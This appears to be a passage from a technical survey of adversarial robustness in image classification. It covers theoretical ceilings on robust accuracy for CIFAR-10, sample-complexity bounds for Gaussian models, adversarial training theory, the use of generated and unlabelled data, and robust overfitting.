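With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to turn three images of different classes into the same image. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, added these larger conflicts to the graph. The probabilities of the correct labels within any conflicting group can add up to at most 1. Maximising the weighted average of $q_v$ under this constraint is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard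 software can solve exactly.

The best achievable robust accuracy can depend on conflicts among three or more images, as well as between pairs. Suppose three images, each from a different class, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Once the perturbation budget reaches 1, every two images conflict because both can be moved to the same point, but all three can be moved to the same point only once the budget reaches about 1.15. Between these budgets, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each contested point is right half the time. Above 1.15, the best achievable accuracy is a third. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input gets only one of the three images right in either case, so random answers can help when there are more than two classes. They never help with two classes.

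The number of possible groups grows so fast that the full calculation is infeasible for ten classes. Dai and colleagues instead bounded the minimum error, using small groups for the lower bound and a theorem about graphs for the upper bound. The two bounds were nearly equal at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, they found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, but including them did not change the result.

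The bound on the CIFAR-10 error was zero for budgets of 1 and 2 because images of different classes are mostly far apart. The nearest image of another class is on average 8.2 away for a deer and 10.9 for a truck, so a typical deer image doesn't conflict with any image of another class until the budget exceeds 4. Conflicts appear first between a few pairs of classes, especially birds and deer.

Trained networks did far worse than the bound, even on their own training images. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions, on 1,000 images each of aeroplanes, birds and ships. The error stayed around 60% at a budget where the minimum was close to zero, compared with 67% for guessing among the three classes. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Leaving out the images that even the optimal classifier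 gets wrong raised the error at a budget of 3 from 57% to 64%. At these budgets, which are well above the usual 0.5, part of the problem is that adversarial training fails to find a good fit even though one exists.

### Why a finite sample gives an optimistic answer

A minimum error of zero on the training images does not mean that a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on new ones. The best classifier for the full distribution has an average robust error over random samples equal to the robust Bayes error. The best classifier for a particular sample does at least as well on that sample, and may do better by fitting the sample's peculiarities. The minimum error for a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the robust Bayes error, and it can be much lower.

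In high dimensions the difference can be as large as possible. For example, two Gaussian classes might have 3,072 independent features of variance 1, with means at distance 1 from the origin in opposite directions. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker can move both means to the origin, so the robust Bayes error is 50%. But two random inputs from different classes are typically about 78 apart. A sample of several thousand would contain no conflicts until the budget passed 30, so at a budget of 1 the matching calculation would give a minimum error of zero. In 2021 simulations with Gaussian data, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound from a sample was close to the true optimum in two dimensions but too low in 100.

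More images bring more conflicts, which raise the minimum error. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues obtained a minimum error of 8.8% from 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% from the whole training set. They obtained 7.7% from 1,000 test images per class, so the training images are not unusual, and the bound was still rising with sample size.

In the two-class CIFAR-10 experiments of 2021, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1 reduced the loss on the training images to the theoretical minimum of zero. On test images, the same network had a loss of around 1 and a robust accuracy just above 50%, hardly better than always predicting the same class. A bound of zero may therefore be of little use for judging performance on new images. A method that memorises the training set can also reach the bound, so the result leaves open whether a better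 classifier for new images exists.

### Ceilings from ambiguous labels

Some photographs do not contain enough information to determine their class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of an animal that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If 70% of such images show cats, no classifier can be right on more than 70% of them, with or without an attack.

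Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness adds to this uncertainty, because a robust classifier must give the same label to everything within the budget around an input. They model this by averaging the data distribution over the area around each input, an operation called convolution. On a line where everything left of 0 is a cat and everything right of it is a dog, averaging over a distance of 0.5 in each direction makes the label uncertain for all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The averaged distribution therefore has a higher Bayes error than the original.

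Zhang and Sun's ceiling is for certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees the correct label under every allowed perturbation. They estimate a maximum of 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best methods improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if the estimate is right, certified training has little left to gain. However, CIFAR-10 gives one label per image and no probabilities, so any estimate of ambiguity depends on assumptions about the distribution between the images. The conflict graph avoids these assumptions, but therefore misses any ambiguity absent from the sample. Because Zhang and Sun's ceiling applies to certified accuracy and falls as the perturbation budget grows, 67.49% is not comparable with RobustBench scores at ℓ∞ 8/255.

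Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement, met when most perturbations leave the label correct. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives a limit for this case too, based on the Bayes error within a much smaller neighbourhood of each input.

### Extrapolating from larger networks and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the ceiling by measuring how robust accuracy improves with scale and extending the trend. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The 50,000 real training images were far too few, so they used between 5 million and 100 million images from generative models.

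They produced these images at seven levels of quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average features of generated and real images and how those features vary together. A perfect match scores 0, and their generators scored from 35.54 to 1.65. Most images appeared only once in training, so that the results would reflect the value of new data rather than repetition.

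They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images,

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the FID, fitted the formula to five of the seven quality levels, and used the other two to check its predictions. With unlimited weights and unlimited data at an FID of 0, and with the loss converted to accuracy, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

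This plateau is far beyond anything they trained. Their best network used 300 million generated images and somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. With such a long extrapolation, a small error in the fitted exponents could move the plateau considerably.

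Even a perfect fit would describe only one family of networks trained in one way. Accuracy could level off higher with another architecture or training method, so the plateau is not strictly an estimate of the robust Bayes error. An FID of 0 would not guarantee perfect data either, because two sets of images can match in the averages that FID compares and still differ in other ways.

Bartoldson and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, people disagreed that one altered photograph of a horse still showed a horse. Human accuracy on attacked images would therefore also level off near 90%. The benchmark still scores these images against their original labels, so it counts a network as wrong if it gives one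 the label that people would give it.

Perturbations at 8/255 are usually too small to change what a person sees, but they are probably more likely to do so when the attacked network is robust. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust network responds less to those patterns, so the attack has to alter the visible shape of the object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. They conclude that attacks should be required to produce images that still show their original class, since otherwise perfect robust accuracy is impossible.

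This conclusion seems inconsistent with the absence of conflicts between cats and horses at the same budget. Both can hold if the real photograph that would cause the conflict exists but is missing from a few thousand samples. If an altered horse looks like a deer, then some deer could plausibly produce nearly the same image, and no classifier could classify both correctly. But the fact that people see a deer does not prove that such a deer exists. A classifier might also detect traces of the horse that people overlook and the attacker cannot remove, in which case the true ceiling would be above 90%.

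Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement between the two 90% figures as support for both. The agreement is suggestive but could be a coincidence, since one figure is the limit of a fitted curve and the other comes from people looking at images chosen because they fooled a single network.

### The best networks against the ceilings

The table sets these estimates for CIFAR-10 beside the best score on RobustBench.

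| Quantity | Robust accuracy | Budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, April 2026 | 73.71% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Measured on test images |
| Scaling-law plateau | about 90% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Extrapolated from training runs |
| People | about 90% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Estimated from a small experiment |
| Conflict limit, cats and horses | 100% | ℓ∞ up to 0.1 | Computed for 4,000 training images |
| Conflict limit, all ten classes | 100% | ℓ2 up to 2 | Computed for the training set |

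None of these ceilings applies to ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is usually tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

If 90% is right, the best CIFAR-10 network is about 16 points below the optimum. That gap is an extrapolation, because nobody has built a classifier that comes near 90%. The gap of roughly 20 points between this network and the average leaderboard model is measured. Given the evidence, the best network's gap to the optimum could be close to zero or as large as 26 points.

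## How limited training data lowers robust test accuracy

Having too few training images can be enough to keep a network below the best achievable robust accuracy. For Gaussian data, there is a formula for this optimum, so one can calculate how much a small training set lowers robust accuracy.

### One sample for clean accuracy, many for robust accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues studied two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d features. They assumed that μ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about ±1, and that σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget ε. The learning algorithm does not know μ and estimates it from n labelled samples by multiplying each input by its label and averaging:

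$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i .$$

Multiplying by the label flips the sign of the inputs in the negative class, so every term is μ plus noise. The average is μ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each feature. The classifier returns the sign of $\hat w^\top x$.

With high probability, a single sample gives this classifier a clean error of at most 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d samples are enough for a robust error of at most 1% when ε lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and ¼. For smaller ε, one sample is enough to reach the same robust error.

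For example, let d be 10,000, let every entry of μ be 1, and let σ be 5 and ε be 0.5. The attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the robust error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\hat w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1}{\sigma\|\hat w\|}\right),$$

and setting ε to zero gives the clean error. The table shows both for a typical training set.

| Samples n | Average size of a weight | Clean error | Robust error |
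|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.004% | 99.998% |
| 2 | 2.93 | below 0.00001% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 2.15 | below 0.00001% | 71% |
| 8 | 1.63 | below 0.00001% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 1.30 | below 0.00001% | 0.0006% |
| Unlimited | 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The robust error varies somewhat between training sets. At n = 4, it is between about 65% and 77% for two-thirds of them. The optimum, $\hat w=\mu$, has a robust error of about 10⁻²³.

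With one sample, each learned weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. The noise does little harm on clean inputs because the errors are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel over 10,000 features, leaving an average score of about 10,000 for an input of the positive class. The attacker prevents this cancellation by choosing the direction of each change according to the sign of that feature's weight. The drop in the score then depends on the absolute size of every weight, including the noise. The average size is 4.07, so the attack lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 20,300, which is about twice the original score. If every weight had its true value of 1, the same attack would lower the score by only 5,000.

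The √d follows from the same reasoning. When noise dominates the weights, their average size is about 0.8σ/√n. The attacker overcomes the average score if ε times this size exceeds 1, which happens when n is below about 0.64ε²σ². In the example, this break-even point is 4 samples, which agrees with the table. If σ grows like $d^{1/4}$, as the theorem allows, then σ² grows like √d, and so does the break-even point. Clean accuracy still needs only one sample, because the one-sample error depends on √d/σ², which stays constant. If σ stayed fixed at 5, the break-even point would stay near 4 samples even in a million dimensions, so a higher dimension alone would not increase the number of samples needed.

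### Which learning algorithms the lower bound covers

Another method might need fewer samples than averaging does. In the example, an algorithm that assumed all 10,000 means were equal would need only one sample, since it would only have to learn their common sign. To rule out such shortcuts, Schmidt and colleagues drew each entry of μ at random from a standard normal distribution. They proved that when σ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$ and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is about the error of a classifier that ignores its input.

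The bound covers every function from n labelled samples to a binary classifier, so it holds even with a larger network or unlimited computing time. The proof resembles the derivation of the optimal direction for Gaussian data. Given the samples, the best estimate of μ is z, their label-signed average multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given only the training data, a new positive input is Gaussian around z and a new negative one is Gaussian around −z, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones, which gives both classes the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

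This attack stays within the budget if no entry of z is larger than ε. The entries have standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of d such entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that, which is where the logarithm comes from. For any n, the expected robust error is at least

$$\frac12\Pr\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\right),$$

where v has d independent standard normal entries. The attacker needs the training samples but not the classifier, and uses only one perturbation per class. The same perturbations therefore transfer to every classifier that anyone could train on those samples.

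In the example with σ = 5, this bound is almost zero even for one sample, so the failures in the table come from the averaging method. With σ = 8 and random means, the bound is about 29% for one sample. Averaging one sample still gives a clean error of only about 6%, and someone who knew μ could reduce the robust error to almost zero. The shortage of data alone therefore lowers the robust accuracy of every learning algorithm by at least 29 points in this case.

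Dan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the class means are random. They proved limits on how well any algorithm can perform for the worst-case means, and gave an efficient estimator that reaches those limits. The limits depend on how far apart the class means remain after the attack, relative to the noise.

The bound depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also considered data in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d samples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one sample, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1.

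Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding should help there too. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values. They also trained networks on different-sized subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, as in the Gaussian model.

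### Exact results for adversarial training

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues gives sample sizes only up to unknown constants, and its classifier is a simple average. Later work calculated the exact error of adversarial training itself, for linear classifiers, in the limit where the number of samples n and the dimension d grow with a fixed ratio n/d. A linear rule is optimal for the Gaussian classes when every feature has equal noise. The training problem is also convex, so gradient descent can solve it. The whole gap to the optimum therefore comes from the training loss and the limited data.

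Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, found a sharp threshold δ\* in this ratio. Below it, some linear rule almost certainly classifies every training input correctly under attack. Above it, almost certainly none does. For an ℓ2 attacker and noise of variance 1 in every feature, the threshold is

$$\delta_*=\left(\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\varepsilon_0\sqrt{1+t^2}-t)V+\sqrt{1+t^2}\,g\big)_+^2\Big]\right)^{-1},$$

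where V is the length of μ, ε₀ is the budget divided by V, g is a standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If V is 1, the threshold is about 3.7 samples per dimension without an attack and about 1.5 with a budget of 0.5.

With a budget of 0.5, the best achievable robust accuracy is about 69%, but adversarial training with 1,000 features and 1,400 samples reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set. Even if the trained rule were optimal on new inputs, the train–test gap would be about 31 points.

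Below the threshold, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks also has no advantage over ordinary training. Gradient descent on either loss converges to the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training input. An ℓ2 attacker reduces every input's distance to the boundary by the same ε, so the widest-margin direction stays the same. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the direction changes, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that clean accuracy falls. Above the threshold, they found that ℓ2 adversarial training improves clean accuracy, while ℓ∞ training improves it at small budgets and lowers it at larger ones.

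Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, compared the exact error of adversarial training with the robust Bayes error. For ℓ∞ attacks, they calculated that the robust error falls towards the optimum as the number of samples per dimension grows. Simulations with only 200 features closely matched the predictions. For ℓ2 attacks, they proved that the error converges to the optimum for any perturbation budget used in training, from zero up to the distance of the class means from the origin. Ordinary training, which has a budget of zero, also converges to the optimum because the clean-optimal and robust-optimal directions coincide in this setting.

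The best training budget also grew as the number of samples fell, and it was typically larger than the attack's budget at test time. Training and testing with the same budget may therefore give lower robust accuracy than the data allows.

More data does not always make the choice between adversarial and ordinary training irrelevant. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues modelled inputs as a single Gaussian cloud, with labels from a noisy linear rule. They divided the features into blocks that can differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to the attack. With one block, the difference in robust error between the two training methods shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so it vanishes with enough data.

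With two blocks, the difference can persist however large n/d becomes. Tanner and colleagues split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until the attacker moves them across the boundary. They proved that, under certain conditions, shifting protection towards the more vulnerable block raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The robust error falls if the attack is weak enough. In their calculations, training with a large enough budget could neutralise an attack aimed mainly at features unrelated to the label. Defending against an attack on relevant features required a carefully chosen training budget.

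All these results describe what particular training methods achieve, so they do not show how much of the remaining gap a better algorithm could close with the same data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at a fixed number of samples per dimension was still unknown.

### When more data widens a gap

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), the gap is the difference in clean test loss between an adversarially trained model and an ordinarily trained one, not the train–test gap or the gap to the optimum. Chen and colleagues proved that this difference can grow with more training data for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. They used the loss $-y\,w^\top x$, which has no minimum unless the weights are bounded, so they limited every weight to the range from −W to W.

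Ordinary training then gives each feature a weight of W or −W, depending on the sign of the feature's label-signed average. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than ε in size, but otherwise sets the weight to zero. With few samples and noisy features, the averages vary widely and most are larger than ε in size, so the two methods usually give the same weights. With more samples, the averages approach the true means. If every true mean is smaller than ε, adversarial training eventually drops every feature, while ordinary training uses them all. The difference in clean loss then grows with every added sample, towards a fixed limit.

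If ε is smaller than every non-zero mean, the difference first grows and then shrinks to zero. The growth can last a long time when ε is only slightly below the smallest non-zero mean. For features with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the difference keeps growing up to at least 18 samples when ε is 0.9, and up to at least 36 when ε is 0.99.

The optimal ℓ∞ classifier for Gaussian data also ignores features with means below ε. More data helps adversarial training identify which features to ignore, and ignoring them increases the difference in clean loss. This increase is therefore not an argument against collecting data for robustness. The linear loss also exaggerates the increase, because it keeps falling as scores rise on inputs that the classifier already labels correctly.

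### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can give a higher robust error than ordinary training when samples are few. In their model, only the first feature carries information about the class. It is exactly r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 features are Gaussian noise. The attacker changes only the first feature, by less than r/2, so a rule that used this feature alone would never make a mistake. There are fewer samples than noise features, and training finds the rule with the widest margin.

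With so few samples in so many dimensions, the noise features also separate the training inputs by class, by chance. The widest-margin rule therefore uses both the first feature and the noise features. Training on attacked inputs moves the classes closer together in the first feature but leaves the noise features unchanged, so the rule shifts weight from the first feature to the noise.

Suppose the data has 1,000 features (d) and 50 training examples (n), the class means are 12 apart on the first feature (r), the noise has variance 1, and the attacker can shift the first feature by 4.5. Under ordinary training, the ratio of the weight on the first feature to the combined weight on the noise is roughly 6 to 4.4. Training on attacked inputs lowers it to 1.5 to 4.4. The formula of Clarysse and colleagues then gives a robust error of about 30% for training on attacked inputs and about 2% for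 ordinary training.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. The Waterbirds experiment used images of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the attacker could brighten or darken only the bird. A network pretrained on ImageNet did worse under attack after adversarial training than after ordinary training when it had fewer than about 200 training images, but adversarial training helped when it had more. With 20 images, the attack changed the network's answers slightly less often after adversarial training, but the network made many more mistakes on clean images. Small subsets of CIFAR-10 gave a similar result when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of pixels. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised the robust error.

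The result assumes an attack that concentrates on the features that identify the class. Clarysse and colleagues extended their proof to attacks with a small ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change over all features, but not to the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Ordinary training on the full CIFAR-10 training set gives practically no robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so adversarial training can hardly lower it.

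### The law of robustness and robust generalisation

Theorists have also studied how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy training labels. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small L limits what an attacker can do. Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 law of robustness applies to models that fit n training points in d dimensions more closely than the label noise should allow. For a broad class of distributions, such a model needs on the order of nd parameters to keep L bounded, far more than it needs for the fit alone. Wu and colleagues later showed that for arbitrary bounded data, L must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$.

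Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, the question of whether a low loss on attacked training inputs carries over to new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two for the squared loss. Let ν² be the variance of the label noise, T the clean training loss and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. No model can have an expected test loss below ν², with or without an attack. On a training input, the attacker can move the output by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most $(\sqrt T+L\rho)^2$. Hence

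$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\;\ge\;\nu^2-(\sqrt T+L\rho)^2 .$$

If ν² is 0.25, T is 0.01, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the difference is at least 0.21. A smooth model that has fitted the noise therefore looks robust on its training set but must perform worse on new inputs.

A family of functions can have such a difference only if it is flexible enough to fit noise, which requires a large L. When More and colleagues measured flexibility over all functions with a given L, their bound on L was of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as without an attacker. When they counted only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depended on ρ. With unlimited data, it approaches $(\nu-\sqrt T)/\rho$, which is 4 in the example. At that value of L, the training loss under attack can be as high as the label noise, and the inequality no longer implies a gap.

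These bounds are weak for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004. The refined bound applies only if ν² − T exceeds a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, and reducing $n^{-1/d}$ to 0.1 would take 10³⁰⁷² images. More and colleagues ran no experiments, and their proof does not cover the cross-entropy loss. The inequality itself does not depend on the dimension and is the more useful part of the result for understanding why fitting noisy labels produces a robust train–test gap.

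### Unlabelled and generated images

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts only labelled samples, which leaves open whether unlabelled inputs could supply the extra data that robustness requires. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model, given enough unlabelled inputs, robust accuracy requires no more labels than clean accuracy does. Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label the remaining inputs, and then performs adversarial training on both sets.

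In the 10,000-dimensional example, a classifier trained on one labelled sample is wrong on only about 0.004% of clean inputs, so its labels for 16 further inputs are almost certainly all correct. Averaging those 16 inputs with their new labels reduces the robust error from nearly 100% to about 0.0006%. This works because the initial classifier only has to be accurate on clean inputs, which is easier than being accurate on adversarial ones.

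Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a larger collection to the CIFAR-10 training set. Their network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which was trained only on the labelled images. On SVHN, they removed the labels from the dataset's own extra training images. Adding these images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gain with the true labels. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that such methods would work less well against attacks on the features that identify the class, but did not test this thoroughly.

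Generated images can replace the additional photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. Using its output as extra training data raised robust accuracy to 66.10%, compared with an earlier result of 57.14% without outside images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69%. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 73.71%, also relied on generated images. Some of the progress between these results came from larger networks and other changes in training, so the differences don't measure the effect of data alone.

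The success of generated images is surprising given the lower bound, because a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs adds no new observations. Training a generator and then a classifier on its output is still a function from the training samples to a classifier, so the bound applies to it in the Gaussian model with random means. On photographs, however, the generator can contribute the assumptions about images built into its architecture and training method. The gains show that adversarial training on the 50,000 photographs had not extracted all their usable information, so at least part of the apparent data shortage was a shortcoming of that training method.

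## Why robust test accuracy falls as adversarial training continues

Adversarial training on a fixed set of images usually reaches its best robust test accuracy well before the end of the run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust test error after every epoch (one pass through the training set). They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, a network can usually fit its training images completely without getting worse on new ones.

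The table gives the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs, in per cent.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

CIFAR-100 photographs are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes. Rice and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. Their ℓ2 budget was 128/255, though for ImageNet they give both 76/255 and 128/255. For ImageNet, they continued training networks that other researchers had released.

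### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last one. Choosing that epoch by its test error, as in the table, leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. On an 18-layer network, the epoch chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that was best on the test set.

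Several supposed improvements on adversarial training were no better than stopping it early. The reported robust error for TRADES, 43.4%, came from an early epoch. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, with the same architecture and attack, its error was 42.3%. Much of the large apparent gain over plain adversarial training came from comparing a network stopped at its best with one trained for too long.

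Standard remedies for overfitting did not beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, masking a square of each image, and blending pairs of images. With the best settings for each, the 18-layer network finished with a robust error between 48.8% and 55.2%. Weak versions did not prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from fitting the data well. Only adding the unlabelled photographs used by Carmon and colleagues clearly helped, lowering the error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping. Wider networks also reached lower robust errors, although networks of every width got worse with further training.

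Early stopping recovers about 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the resulting 56.8% is about 17 points below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' model achieved against a stronger attack.

Researchers still regarded robust overfitting as an unsolved problem in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks during training with a one-step attack. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images probably suffer less from robust overfitting, because they train on most images only once and have little chance to memorise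 them.

### Hard training images

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) traced the decline in robust test accuracy to the hardest training images, meaning those with the highest average loss under attack over the whole of training. The hardest images in a class are varied, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled, while the easiest look much alike.

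They then trained 18-layer networks for 200 epochs on sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class. With the easiest images, robust test error did not rise late in training. With random images it rose as usual, and with the hardest images the overfitting was so severe that training failed. Ordinary training on the hard images still produced a useful classifier, so these images contain information about the classes, and the harm comes from adversarial training on them.

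The same pattern appeared within a single run on the full training set. The loss fell first on the easiest tenth of the images. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hardest images, while robust test error rose.

Liu and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network that fits its attacked training images well. The bound rises with the difficulty of the images and with the perturbation budget, so fitting hard images forces the output to change more sharply between inputs. Discarding the hard images is not a complete solution, because when they added images in order of difficulty, the extra data helped, though only with early stopping.

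### Features that classes share

Some features help to identify more than one class. Wheels, for example, suggest a car or a truck. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks learn such features early in adversarial training and lose them later. When an image shows a car, a wheel feature also raises the score for "truck", which adds to the training loss. Once the loss is small, reducing the weight on wheels lowers it further. But wheels also help to rule out the other classes, so losing this feature makes the network less robust on new images.

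To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, which computes the score for class i as a weighted sum of features. Let $g_k$ be the average value of feature k over attacked test images of class i, and $W_{ik}$ its weight in that class's score. The contributions form a vector $A_i=(g_1W_{i1},\dots,g_nW_{in})$, and the similarity of two classes is the cosine

$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}.$$

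Suppose wheels, a rounded roof and a cargo bed contribute (2, 1, 0) to the score for cars and (2, 0, 1) to the score for trucks. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.8. If wheels contribute only 0.5 to each score, it falls to 0.2. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes, so the sum of the positive similarities over all pairs is between 0 and 90.

Wei and colleagues compared the best and last epochs of training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. At 2/255, robust overfitting was mild and the similarities hardly changed. Both the overfitting and the loss of similarity became more pronounced as the budget grew. They also tested larger budgets:

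| Training budget | Similarity, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

In a further test, they trained a network partly on the probabilities that another network assigned to each class. With these soft labels, the network is penalised less for giving "truck" some score on a picture of a car. The similarities changed little between the best and last epochs, and robust overfitting was weaker.

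The theory behind this explanation is less convincing. Wei and colleagues consider three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ when present, and zero when absent. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to shared ones. They prove that adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero once the budget passes a threshold, which works out to $\tfrac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)$. They also prove that raising $w_2$ from 0 to $w_1$ makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack.

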